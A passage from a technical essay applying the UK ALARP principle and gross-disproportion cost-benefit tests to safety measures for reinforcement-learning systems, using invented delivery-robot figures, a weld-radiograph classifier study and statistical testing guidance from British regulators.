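The multiplier has serious weaknesses as evidence in an ALARP demonstration. It applies only near the budget at which it was measured. In the table, avoiding a collision costs £400 at a budget of 1.0, and a developer who assumed the same cost down to 0.4 would badly underestimate the sacrifice. The penalty also fluctuates during training. If it varies between 350 and 550 at a budget of 0.6, the ratio varies between 1.4 and 2.2, so it could fall above or below a factor of 2. Averaging over many late batches helps, as does repeating the training from different random starting points. The upper and lower limits also assume that the algorithm found the best policy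 for each budget, which it may not have done.

Simulator errors matter more because $\lambda$ is a price per simulated collision. If every policy hits twice as many people on real pavements as in simulation, tightening the budget by one simulated collision avoids two real ones. The ratio at the tightest budget then falls from 2.8 to 1.4, so a developer who used $F = 2$ and stopped short of that budget stopped too early.

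The reward may also be a poor measure of what the firm loses. Developers often add small bonuses to help a policy learn, such as one for facing the right way, and these aren't worth £2 to the firm. Before relying on the price test, a developer should compare two trained policies directly and check that the difference in completed deliveries roughly matches the difference predicted from $\lambda$.

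### When one measure changes the value of another

The example so far has changed one setting at a time, but a developer usually has several measures available, and adopting one can change the benefit of another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer can add a safety filter that prevents 60% of collisions and costs £250,000 over the life of the fleet, mostly because the robots stop more often. Each doubling of training now avoids only 40% as much harm as before, because the filter would have prevented the rest. The ratio for each doubling becomes 2.5 times larger, which moves the stopping point back by exactly one doubling. At $F = 3$, the developer stops after five doublings instead of six.

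The outcome can then depend on which measure the developer considers first. If it starts with training, it completes six doublings, which leave £131,000 of harm. The filter would remove £79,000 of that harm for £250,000, about 3.2 times the benefit, so the developer refuses it. If it starts with the filter, the filter removes £300,000 of harm for the same £250,000, so the developer adopts it and then completes five doublings.

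| Plan | Total sacrifice | Harm left | $S + 3H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £500,000 | £1,500,000 |
| Six doublings | £126,000 | £131,000 | £519,000 |
| Filter and five doublings | £312,000 | £66,000 | £509,000 |
| Filter and six doublings | £376,000 | £52,000 | £533,000 |

Comparing whole plans prevents the order in which measures are considered from affecting the result. The filter with five doublings costs £186,000 more than six doublings alone and avoids another £66,000 of harm, a ratio of 2.8. At $F = 3$, the developer must choose it. A developer who had already paid for the sixth doubling could honestly calculate that the filter was no longer worth fitting, and would have left twice as much harm in place. In practice, Asquith's requirement to do the weighing beforehand means that the developer should compare combinations before spending money on any of them.

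When Greater Anglia upgraded its trains, one measure partly replaced another. According to ORR, the company had proposed work for longer trains, such as extending platforms and moving signals, at around £20 million. Network Rail forecast a much higher cost, which was grossly disproportionate. The new trains were already getting software that opens only the doors beside a platform. The company made full use of this software, so fewer sites needed work and the cost was much lower.

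The 60% in the filter example holds only if the filter catches the same share of collisions however well the policy is trained. That assumption is probably optimistic, because training tends to remove the easy collisions first, and a filter catches those best. If the policy and the filter rely on the same camera, both will miss a pedestrian the camera cannot see. The filter may then block 60% of an untrained policy's collisions but only 30% of a well-trained one's.

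Training with the filter switched on can create a different problem. A blocked action never leads to a collision, so the policy receives no penalty for choosing it and may keep choosing it. The robot then depends on the filter and becomes more dangerous than before if the filter fails. The developer can reduce this effect by penalizing the policy each time the filter intervenes.

Some measures make each other more effective. Widening the margin from 50 to 60 centimetres achieves little if the robot can judge distances only to within 30 centimetres, but it would prevent more collisions with a more accurate sensor. The developer can find out how two measures interact by measuring collisions with neither, with each alone, and with both.

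## Counting what a mitigation costs

Computing time is often the smallest part of the sacrifice. In the delivery-robot example, training one more policy cost about £4,000, but reducing collisions from 0.6 to 0.4 per 1,000 deliveries cost the firm at least £36,000 a year in lost on-time deliveries. The developer must also pay engineers to check the new policy. If the new policy may make the robots react more slowly or endanger people in new ways, those effects should be subtracted from the benefit rather than added to the sacrifice.

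### Lost performance

The invented penalties $\lambda$ from the last section are roughly the on-time deliveries lost for each further collision avoided, so they give yearly totals:

| Budget, in collisions per 1,000 deliveries | Collisions a year | On-time deliveries lost a year, compared with a budget of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 160 | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 20,000 to 30,000 |
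| 0.4 | 80 | 38,000 to 58,000 |

The policy first delays the deliveries that are riskiest to make on time. Outside a busy station, it can push through the crowd and arrive on time, or wait and arrive late. Pushing through earns one unit of reward but risks a penalty of $\lambda$, so it is worthwhile only if the added chance of a collision is below $1/\lambda$. That threshold is one in 200 at the loosest budget and one in 700 at the tightest. Late deliveries are therefore concentrated on the busiest streets, and a developer who looks only at the fleet average may miss a route where few parcels arrive on time.

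The firm may count these losses. ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016) includes continuing losses of revenue among the costs of a measure, for example where it slows trains down. (ORR later withdrew this guidance because the industry already used RSSB's and two sets might confuse people.)

Better training can make a policy both safer and better at its task, as it did for the drone in heavy wind. A developer whose policy still makes avoidable mistakes should correct the training before assuming that reducing collisions will also reduce deliveries.

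### Fresh checks and slower reactions

Retraining can change a policy's behaviour everywhere, even if the developer only wanted a wider margin. Old test results are then much weaker evidence about the new version, so the developer has to repeat the verification, update the safety case and perhaps seek approval again.

Approval can be very expensive even when the work stays the same. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the final report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, describes the removal of asbestos from a closed reactor at Winfrith. After four years of progress, the approved work plan was withdrawn because of a change of regulators. The site's operator had to get its own asbestos licence, although its contractor already had one. The resulting 12-month delay cost around £4 million in staff and contractors, and postponing the next phase added £4.5 million.

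A robot developer's checks will cost much less, but they may still cost more than the training. The developer can count them as a cost of a safety measure only if the measure made them necessary. Suppose a round of checks costs £60,000 and the firm was already going to release a new policy next month. If that release includes a wider margin, the firm can count only the extra testing that the margin needs, not the full £60,000.

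A safety filter takes time to check each action, and the robot keeps moving while it does so. A robot that travels at speed $v$, takes time $\tau$ to react and brakes at a rate $a$ needs a stopping distance of

$$D = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

In an invented example, the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes a tenth of a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so it stops in about 53 centimetres. If the filter adds another tenth of a second to the reaction time, the robot needs about 68 centimetres. That extra 15 centimetres is more than the 10 the developer would gain by widening the margin from 50 to 60 centimetres.

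This delay is easy to miss in a simulator that pauses while the filter calculates. The developer should therefore measure collisions with the filter running at its real speed on the computer the robot will carry.

### When caution causes harm

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) argued that excessive safety constraints might, under certain conditions, make a system less safe overall. Bragg worked for the missile manufacturer MBDA and Habli for the University of York. Their paper outlines a safety case and supports this claim with reasoning rather than experiments.

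Part of that reasoning is that policies, like children who touch something hot, can learn from mistakes, so a policy that never makes one may learn less about what is dangerous. Constraints also reflect their designers' idea of safety, which may be too pessimistic, so they can keep a policy from discovering a safer way to act. Bragg and Habli suggest letting the system learn in a simulation where it can't hurt anyone, though they warn about the gap between simulation and reality. For a policy that stops learning before release, a good simulator removes most of this problem, because the developer can let the robot crash thousands of times in training and apply the strict limit only to the finished policy.

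They also point out that forcing a system into a restricted "safe" state during operation can be worse than letting it carry on. A self-driving car, for example, might do better to keep control until it has slowed down than to hand over immediately to a driver who isn't ready. Using a simulator doesn't remove this problem.

The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* describes a case of excessive precaution outside machine learning. Hitachi-GE wanted to build a reactor in Britain with its spent-fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for that reactor type. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a plant with a fundamentally different design. The alternatives included a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. The taskforce said these alternatives were grossly disproportionate and that some would have increased the risk. The regulator eventually accepted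 the original design.

Overcautious braking can cause harm in the same way. Suppose a self-driving van is travelling at 30 miles an hour with a car one second behind it, and the car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The van misclassifies a plastic bag as a child and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Even if the driver then brakes just as hard, the car hits the van at about 23 miles an hour. If the van had slowed at 3 metres per second squared, the driver could have stopped in time. The gentler response would be worse if the object were a child, so the developer has to decide how high the estimated probability of a child must be before the van brakes hard.

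A stricter filter causes more needless stops, because most of the actions it blocks would have been harmless. The developer can set the filter to stop a robot whenever the estimated chance of a collision exceeds some threshold. All of the figures below are invented. Suppose the robot fleet has 200 collisions a year without a filter, and one needless stop in 2,000 makes somebody walk or cycle into the robot.

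| Filter threshold | Collisions caused by the robot's movement | Needless stops | Collisions caused by needless stops | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 10% | 120 | 20,000 | 10 | 130 |
| 5% | 80 | 60,000 | 30 | 110 |
| 2% | 60 | 160,000 | 80 | 140 |
| 1% | 50 | 400,000 | 200 | 250 |

If every collision does equal harm, 5% is the safest of these settings. Lowering the threshold to 2% adds 30 collisions a year, and lowering it to 1% makes the robots less safe than they would be with no filter.

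A developer could easily choose 2% after an appraisal that looked careful. Going from 5% to 2% adds 100,000 stops. If each lasts six seconds, the robots lose about 167 hours, a sacrifice of £1,000 at £6 an hour. Moving robots cause 20 fewer collisions, worth £10,000 at £500 each. The measure looks justified at any disproportion factor, but only because the developer left out the 50 extra people who ran into a stationary robot.

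A developer can make the same omission in training. If $c_t$ is 1 only when the robot hits something, the policy receives no penalty when someone hits the robot, so it will learn to stop whenever the situation is uncertain. The developer needs to count both kinds of collision and simulate people behind the robot who take a realistic time to react.

Larger margins have a similar effect, which can begin suddenly. On a pavement 2 metres wide, a robot and a pedestrian who are each 50 centimetres wide leave 1 metre of free space. If each keeps 20 centimetres from the edge, they can pass 60 centimetres apart. Widening the margin from 50 to 60 centimetres does not reduce performance on this pavement, but at 61 the robot must stop for every person it meets. It then stands in the way, and a wheelchair user may have to go into the road to get round it. A developer who tested only 50 and 70 centimetres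 would see a large loss of performance and could wrongly conclude that any margin wider than 50 would cause one.

### Risk moved onto other people

A measure has less benefit if it moves risk onto other people. HSE illustrates this with a chemical site that replaces a bulk tank with drums. The smaller store is safer for people outside the site but puts the workers who change the drums in more danger. The operator must take the workers' risk into account, but only to the extent that the operator controls it.

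It matters that the added risk reduces the benefit and does not increase the sacrifice. Let $B$ be the value of the harm that a measure avoids and $A$ the value of the harm it adds. The developer may refuse the measure if

$$S > F\,(B - A).$$

Suppose a measure costs £40,000, prevents £30,000 of harm and causes £18,000 of new harm, and that $F$ is 3. The net benefit is £12,000. Three times that is £36,000, which is less than the cost, so the developer may refuse the measure. If the developer had instead added the £18,000 to the cost, they would have compared £58,000 with £90,000, and the measure would have seemed compulsory. That method gives the new harm only a third of the weight it should have, because it doesn't multiply that harm by $F$.

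The opposite mistake is to count a financial saving as a safety benefit. UKOPA notes that some duty-holders count the avoided cost of rebuilding a damaged plant this way, when they should subtract it from the sacrifice. The disproportion factor then multiplies the saving, which biases the result in favour of safety.

A policy can protect its cargo at the expense of bystanders. Suppose a firm delivers glassware, and its developer counts breakages and collisions in the same cost budget. Hard braking breaks glasses, so the policy learns to brake gently and takes longer to stop. Breakages fall from 300 a year to 100, while collisions with people rise from 20 to 60. The total falls from 320 to 160, so the new policy meets a budget that the old policy would have exceeded.

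In an ALARP appraisal, HSE considers only risks to people, so the 200 unbroken parcels count as a saving to the company, while 40 more people a year are being hit. The developer should therefore treat a return to firm braking as a possible safety measure. If each breakage costs £30 and each collision does £500 of harm (also invented figures), firm braking costs £6,000 in breakages and avoids £20,000 of harm, so the company must go back to it. The developer can prevent the problem by putting the price of broken glass in the reward and keeping the cost budget for injuries. If the robot carried acid, a spill could hurt someone, so that part of the cargo damage would belong in the cost budget.

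HSE's condition about control is harder to apply. Suppose a tighter budget makes the robots so slow that customers switch to deliveries by van, and the vans injure people. If the same firm runs the vans, it controls the added risk and should subtract it. If a competitor runs them, HSE's wording suggests that the firm should leave it out, even though people are still injured. The nuclear taskforce found a similar gap in defence, where delaying safety improvements in a dockyard could affect safety at sea, and nobody had a duty to minimise risk across the whole system. It recommended making one body responsible for considering that overall risk. Pavement robots and delivery vans have no such body, so the best a developer can do is report the likely shift to vans next to the main calculation.

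### Whether customers' losses count

Late parcels also inconvenience the people waiting for them. Suppose that tightening the budget from 0.6 to 0.4 loses 22,500 on-time deliveries, which is within the range the penalties allow. The firm loses £2 on each, or £45,000, and avoids £20,000 of harm, a ratio of about 2.3. At $F = 3$, it must tighten the budget. If each late parcel also costs the customer £1.50 in wasted time (also an invented figure), the total loss is £78,750 and the ratio is 3.9. The firm could then refuse, provided that the customers' losses count as sacrifice.

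Under the regulators' guidance, costs that fall on people other than the duty-holder don't count. *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (Rushton, 2006), a talk to pipeline operators by an HSE specialist inspector, included only the costs incurred by the duty-holder. ORR likewise excluded passengers' inconvenience and their spending on other transport, but it allowed a railway company to count compensation it paid them. A delivery firm can therefore include the £33,750 only if it refunds customers £1.50 for each late parcel.

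The railway industry challenged this rule when ORR consulted on an earlier version, and ORR's *Internal Guidance on Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA)* (2008) records the objections. Network Rail wanted companies to be able to consider costs to other firms they had contracts with. Passenger Focus, which represented passengers, thought it odd to count benefits to third parties but not costs to them. ORR replied that the legal test compares the duty-holder's net costs with the safety benefits to society, which describes the asymmetry accurately but does little to justify it.

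A better justification is that the firm's duty exists to protect other people. A pedestrian gets nothing from a stranger's parcel and did not agree to the risk, so it seems wrong to let the stranger's convenience excuse the firm. The firm also bears some of its customers' losses already when they cancel orders or demand refunds, so counting those losses again would exaggerate the sacrifice. Claims about convenience are also hard to check, and a large firm could defeat almost any safety measure by multiplying a few pence by millions of customers.

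The rule gives strange results when the service is free. A charity that lends out toys by robot loses no revenue if they arrive late, so under the rule its sacrifice is close to zero. It would have to tighten its risk budget much further than a commercial firm whose robots use the same streets, perhaps until it hardly delivered anything.

If the charity delivered hot meals to frail people, however, missed meals could damage their health. This is harm to people from a service the charity controls, so it should reduce the benefit of tightening, and the disproportion factor should apply to it. The same applies to an overcautious medical policy that withholds a treatment patients need. The dispute is then only about losses that do not hurt anyone, such as a late toy or a cold pizza.

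The nuclear taskforce wanted a broader test. It pointed out that each reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid about 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year, with effects on public health, but that regulators cannot consider this in individual decisions. HSE's framework leaves such matters to the government. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* therefore recommends new regulations under the 1974 Act. Duty-holders and regulators would judge whether a measure was proportionate, partly by considering whether it "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place", wholly or in part.

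This would affect robots as well as nuclear reactors. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, sees important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. The Treasury said the government was taking forward all the taskforce's recommendations and expected to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. HSE said in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors.

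Regulations like these would give the delivery firm a reason to mention its customers, but it might no longer need to mention them. The taskforce would also remove the requirement for *gross* disproportion, so a firm that had to give up £45,000 to avoid £20,000 of harm could probably refuse on the basis of its own costs alone.

Under the present guidance, a developer should base its decision on its own net costs and show customers' losses on a separate line. A reviewer can then see whether those losses would change the decision, and the developer won't have to redo the analysis if the law changes.

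### Inflated claims

The developer estimates the sacrifice a mitigation requires, and usually benefits from a high estimate. Rushton told the pipeline operators that cost-benefit analysis supported perhaps one in ten plausible proposals. If most analyses lead developers to reject the proposal, much depends on whether they estimate the sacrifice honestly.

Suppose a developer refuses to fit a better sensor that would prevent £60,000 of harm over five years. The table shows the costs the developer claims and those that might remain after a review. All figures are invented.

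| Item | Developer's claim | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | £90,000 | £50,000 |
| Deliveries missed during fitting | £30,000 | £0 |
| Slower deliveries afterwards | £100,000 | £70,000 |
| Verification | £60,000 | £15,000 |
| Repairs avoided | Not counted | −£25,000 |
| Total | £280,000 | £110,000 |
| Sacrifice ÷ harm avoided | 4.7 | 1.8 |

At $F = 3$, the developer could refuse the mitigation on its own figures but not on the reviewer's. Modest changes to the figures can be enough to reverse the decision. Here the developer had priced a more expensive sensor than it needed, which UKOPA calls gold plating. The reviewer should ask for a quotation for the cheapest sensor that achieves the claimed risk reduction.

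The firm can avoid the missed deliveries by fitting the sensors during the robots' planned maintenance. If lost business weighs heavily in a duty-holder's decision to reject a measure, UKOPA expects the duty-holder to show that rescheduling the work would not change the result. UKOPA also distinguishes lost production from deferred production. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform can be produced later, so the operator can count the cost of the delay but not the value of the oil. Similarly, if a parcel arrives a day late and still earns its fee, the firm can count the cost of the delay but not the fee.

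The calculation must subtract the saving on repairs from the mitigation's cost. Network Rail asked to decide for itself whether to subtract commercial benefits from costs, and ORR refused because a safety measure costs less overall when it avoids other spending.

Slower deliveries are the hardest item to check, because the measured slowdown depends on how well the developer trained the alternative policy. If a team spends six months improving the policy it wants to release and one night training the safer one, much of the difference between them will come from the extra work. The reviewer should ask for the number of training runs and the time spent on each policy, and for results from several random starting points on the same missions. The developer should report collisions and completed deliveries together for every setting it tried, including those it rejected. If it spent much less effort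 on the safer policy, it should train that policy properly before claiming that it slows deliveries.

Some additions to the cost are legitimate. ORR accepted the cost of borrowing and an allowance for project overruns. It also multiplied costs that excluded VAT and similar taxes by 1.19, because the values used for injuries are at prices that include them. The reviewer should check that the developer has not made the same allowance twice, for instance by adding an overrun margin to a quotation that already contains one. Costs in later years also need discounting. At 3.5%, £20,000 a year for ten years is worth about £166,000 today, not £200,000.

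Even the developer's original figures might not justify the refusal. UKOPA warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the developer has already used the extreme values, a ratio less than three times the disproportion factor is not compelling evidence against a measure. The claimed ratio of 4.7 is only about 1.6 times the disproportion factor of 3, so the reviewer could send the analysis back before questioning any of the costs.

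## Deciding how much testing is enough

A developer whose estimates are too uncertain to justify refusing a measure can run more tests. Testing costs money and removes no hazard by itself. A test is useful only if some possible result would make the developer choose a different option, so the developer can calculate in advance the most a test could be worth.

### The value of information

Suppose a fleet will cause £200,000 of harm, and a £60,000 sensor might prevent either £100,000 or £10,000 of it. The developer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely (all figures are invented). The table shows the sum of the sacrifice and the remaining harm, for now counting a pound of each equally.

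| | Sensor works well | Sensor works poorly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the sensor | £160,000 | £250,000 | £205,000 |
| Leave it out | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |

1. The best expected cost now is £200,000, so the developer would leave the sensor out.
2. After a perfect test, the developer would fit the sensor only if it worked well. The cost would be £160,000 half the time and £200,000 the other half, or £180,000 on average.
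3. The difference, £20,000, is the most that any test could be worth.

A real trial can give the wrong answer. Suppose it is right 80% of the time. After a good result, the developer fits the sensor, at an average cost of £178,000. After a bad result, the developer leaves it out, at an average cost of £200,000. The average across both results is £189,000, so this trial is worth at most £11,000.

In general, let $C(a,\theta)$ be the cost of option $a$ when the unknown facts are $\theta$, and let $z$ be the test result. The value of the test is

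$$\min_a \mathbb{E}_\theta[C(a,\theta)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\min_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid z}[C(a,\theta)]\right].$$

The first term is the best expected cost now, and the second is the expected best cost after the new data arrive.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to use these methods to plan a study. A study is worth running if its value exceeds its cost, and the best sample size is the one that maximises value minus cost. In public health, the paper's subject, analysts multiply the value per person by the number of people the decision will affect. The value of testing a policy similarly grows with the number of robots that will run it, so a developer with 1,000 robots should usually test more than a developer with ten.

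The disproportion factor can determine whether a test is worth running. At $F = 3$, each pound of harm counts three times, so leaving the sensor out costs a weighted £600,000, while fitting it costs £495,000 on average. The developer must therefore fit it. Even after a bad result from the 80% trial, the average cost of fitting would rise only to £576,000, so the trial cannot change the decision and is worth nothing. A developer who ran it anyway, with the robots still on the street, would be delaying a measure that the law already required.

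### Reading weld radiographs

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply this method to a trained model. Three of the five list HSE among their affiliations. Their example is a neural network that examines radiographs (X-ray images) of welds for cracks, porosity (small gas pockets) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not fill the joint. They compare three ways of reading the images:

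- *Manual.* An inspector reads every radiograph, at £350 each, and never makes a mistake.
- *Automated.* The network reads every radiograph, and the firm repairs whatever it reports.
- *Hybrid.* The network reads every radiograph, and the inspector checks those in which it reports a crack or lack of penetration.

Repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. If nobody repairs a weld that lacks penetration, it leads to a failure. Three times out of four, this is a failure such as a leak, which costs about £50,000. The rest of the time, it is a failure such as a rupture, which costs £240,000 on average. The overall average is £97,500. An unrepaired crack costs half that, and unrepaired porosity a tenth.

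The network misclassified 15 of 246 test images. Di Francesco and colleagues treat its error rates as uncertain and start from a uniform prior, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary image for each of the four possible answers to each row of the error table. For example, the network classified two of 64 cracked welds as sound. With the imaginary images, this becomes three of 68, or 4.4%. At £48,750 for each missed crack, misses add about £2,150 to the expected cost of classifying a cracked weld.

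| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

These are expected costs per radiograph, including repairs and failures. The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, and manual reading by the inspector is cheapest for defective ones. Compared with manual reading, the hybrid saves £306 on a sound weld but costs an average of £1,666 more on a defective one if the three defects are equally common. The hybrid is therefore preferable when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

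Di Francesco and colleagues then estimate the value of further verifying the network. For sound welds, they find it would be worth nothing, because no result is likely to change the best method. It is worth most for lack of penetration, where the network got all 60 test images right and might be good enough to replace the inspector. For 100 radiographs showing this defect, they put the value of perfect verification at £5,107.

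That figure is an upper limit, and a test that costs less may still be a waste of money. Using the paper's costs, the network would have to classify at least 211 more images of this defect without error before automated reading became cheaper than manual. A batch of 200 would be worth nothing because it could not change the choice, while a batch of 500 would be worth roughly £1,800 per 100 radiographs. If an inspector had to label each test image at £350, the batch of 500 would cost £175,000, which only a firm with nearly 10,000 such welds to read could justify.

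The ceiling also seems too high. The published inputs give a ceiling of about £3,300 if perfect verification reveals only the network's error rates, and about £5,100 if it also reveals how much each failure would cost, which no test of the network could do.

### Whether the weld calculation shows that a risk is ALARP

Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that model risk has reached ALARP when further verification costs more than it saves. This is a sensible rule for when to stop testing, but the risk may still not be ALARP at that point. Suppose a firm knows precisely that its network misses 5% of cracks. More tests would be worthless, but spending a few thousand pounds on retraining might halve the misses.

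The calculation also leaves out the disproportion factor. On a project with 900 sound welds and 100 cracked ones, the hybrid would cost about £66,000 less overall than manual reading, so the paper's method selects it. It would save £281,000 on inspection and repairs but leave about four cracks unrepaired, with an expected failure cost of £215,000. Keeping the inspector would therefore cost only 1.3 times the harm it avoids. If those failures hurt people, a disproportion factor of $F = 3$ would require the firm to keep the inspector. The hybrid would then be acceptable only if more than about 95% of the welds were sound, instead of the 87% that the paper gives for a project where cracks are the only defect.

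Manual reading by a qualified inspector is established practice in several industries, and HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis override established good practice.

The paper assigns a single cost to each failure, which makes the factor hard to apply correctly, because $F$ should multiply the cost of deaths and injuries but not the cost of lost production. The average rupture in the example costs £240,000, about a tenth of the value ORR gives for preventing one death, so that figure would be far too low for a vessel that people work beside. Di Francesco and colleagues say that users can substitute other cost models, and a firm preparing an ALARP demonstration should use one that lists harm to people separately.

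They accept that a perfect inspector is unrealistic, and assumed one to give the network the hardest possible competition. The assumption matters a great deal for fully automated reading, because an inspector who missed more than 4.4% of cracks would do worse than the network. It matters much less for the hybrid, because the inspector still checks the cracks that the network reports and will miss the same share of them as before. The hybrid does worse than the inspector alone only on cracks that the network calls sound. If the inspector would have missed a tenth of those, the extra harm from using the hybrid falls by only a tenth.

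A bigger weakness is that the paper compares only three fixed options. Its hybrid sends the inspector only the welds that the network reports as seriously defective, which prevents needless repairs but catches none of the cracks the network missed. A safer hybrid would also send any weld that the network classifies as sound with less than, say, 99% confidence. The firm could set that threshold anywhere, and would have to keep raising it until the extra inspections cost more than $F$ times the harm they avoided.

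### Policies that act in sequence

A robot's mistake changes what it sees next, whereas misreading one radiograph does not change the next. The developer therefore has to test whole missions, and has no short list of true states from which to build an error table.

Nuclear engineers have a standard method for testing systems that act on demand, such as one that shuts down a reactor. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without failing, the developer can claim a failure probability below $p$ with confidence $1-\alpha$ once

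$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha.$$

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, gives a figure of about 46,000 tests for 99% confidence in a failure probability of one in 10,000. About 7,000 are enough for 50% confidence. The tests must match the situations the system will meet in service, in the right proportions, and each must start with the system in an identical state.

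ONR does not accept this method for systems that control something continuously, as a robot's policy does. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) would let an assessor treat a whole trip or mission as one demand, provided the assumptions hold at that level. A delivery might qualify as one demand, but twenty deliveries down the same wet street on the same afternoon are far from independent.

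Even then, the worst failures may never appear. A hypothetical fleet that makes 200,000 deliveries a year and kills one person a century causes one death per 20 million deliveries. To show with 99% confidence that the death rate is no higher than that, the developer would need 92 million deliveries without a death, or 460 years of service. The developer can measure collisions and near misses directly, but must estimate deaths by combining the collision rate with evidence about how often such collisions kill.

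ONR accepts that testing has limits. It wants the safety case for software to rest mainly on the quality of the design and on independent checks, with statistical tests in support. It considers that, with current techniques, the lowest failure rate anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands.

When a test produces no failures, the value of further testing depends heavily on what the developer assumed beforehand. The weld network missed none of the 60 welds that lacked penetration, so its expected failure cost of about £1,500 comes entirely from one imaginary miss that Di Francesco and colleagues added as part of their prior. If they had added a tenth of an image for each possible answer instead of a whole one, the cost of automated reading would have fallen from £4,502 to about £3,160, less than the inspector's £3,350. Statisticians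 use both priors as neutral starting points, yet switching between them reverses the decision here. Zhao and colleagues describe a more cautious approach, conservative Bayesian inference, in which the analyst states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports and then takes the most pessimistic result consistent with them.

A simulator adds an error that extra simulated tests cannot remove. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, a self-driving car has 17 near misses in 500 road tests (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated tests (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the simulated tests to 4,000 yields 102 near misses (2.55%) and raises the confidence to 91%, mainly because the new tests happen to produce near misses at a higher rate. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, the confidence would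 have risen only to 84%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road tests. The simulator meets the requirement after its developers improve it.

They then run 50,000 simulated tests and obtain a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. The interval is narrow, but it applies to the simulator and excludes the 3.4% measured on the road. At that stage the developer would probably learn more from a few hundred more road tests than from another 50,000 simulated ones. Zhao and colleagues also warn that if failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none. A simulator that wrongly produces no failures would then match the road results.

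### When to stop searching for dangerous scenarios

Developers also test to find faults they can fix, often by looking for difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Zhao and colleagues show that looking for difficult situations does not always work better than random testing. Suppose a policy has one fault, which causes a failure in one mission in 1,000, and the developer can run 1,000 tests. The developer can draw missions at random, as they occur in service, or run 50 tests on each of 20 types of situation. The table applies their formulas to these invented figures.

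| Where the fault occurs | Chance that random tests miss it | Chance that 50 tests of each type miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Only in a rare type, 1% of missions | 37% | 0.5% |
| Only in a common type, 50% of missions | 37% | 90% |

The search by type does far better when the fault occurs only in a rare situation, but far worse when the situation is common. The number of faults found is also a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure on average once every 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of those might reduce the risk less than fixing one fault that often causes failures.

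Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and concluded that full coverage is practically impossible in a search for critical scenarios. A developer can measure how much of a defined set of scenarios the search has explored, but the share of the system's weaknesses it has found matters more for safety and is much harder to measure.

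Some searches have a definite stopping rule. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), a study of automated driving, searches a scenario in which another car cuts in, described by three parameters. It checks two indicators every 250 samples after the first 500 and stops when both are high enough. The search stopped at 2,750 samples, just as a separate reference score reached its target of 0.9. One indicator had already passed 0.9 several times while the reference score was still low, so a rule that used it alone would have stopped the search too early. The rule prevents wasted computing, but a score of 0.9 does not show how much harm the undiscovered cases would cause or how easily another 250 samples might find them.

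Zhang and colleagues say that ALARP should govern the search, and that better estimates of risk would help to decide when to stop. But they describe the core of ALARP as controlling risk to an expected level. By that description, a developer could stop at that level even if the next batch of tests would take almost no time or money. Zhao and colleagues also base the stopping rule on the residual risk that assessors will accept.

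A rule closer to British law would compare the cost of the next batch with what it is likely to achieve. Let $p$ be the chance that the batch reveals a new fault, $h$ the harm that the fault would cause if it stayed in the policy, $r$ the cost of fixing it and $c$ the cost of the batch. The developer should continue while

$$p\,(F h - r) > c.$$

Suppose a batch costs £500, a typical new fault would cause £5,000 of harm and cost £2,000 to fix, and $F$ is 2 (invented figures). If one batch in ten reveals a fault, the left side is £800 and the developer should keep testing. If only one in twenty does, the left side is £400 and the developer may stop.

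The developer can estimate $p$ from recent batches, but only for the kinds of fault the search can find. If the simulator contains no dogs on leads, $p$ can fall to zero while the robots still get tangled in leads on real streets. Before stopping, the developer should try a different search method and compare the simulated scenarios with incidents from service. A rare fault that could kill someone also needs its own estimate of $h$, because using an average taken from minor faults would lead the developer to stop too soon.

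## Reviewing a finished policy: a delivery robot

Imrie and colleagues illustrate AMLAS-RL with a simulated delivery vehicle. They built it only to demonstrate their method, but they published its requirements, reward and test results. An assessor can therefore review its policy as if a developer had submitted it for approval, checking first whether it meets its requirements and then whether the developer should have reduced the risk further.

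### The task and the training

The vehicle steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. It has to reach a destination without hitting an obstacle, and a collision ends the mission. It should also spend as little time as possible in eight "unsafe zones", which represent anything that might damage the goods, such as radiation or magnetism. The simulator places everything at random before each mission. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

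There are three requirements:

- The vehicle must reach its destination before the energy runs out in at least 60% of missions.
- It must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
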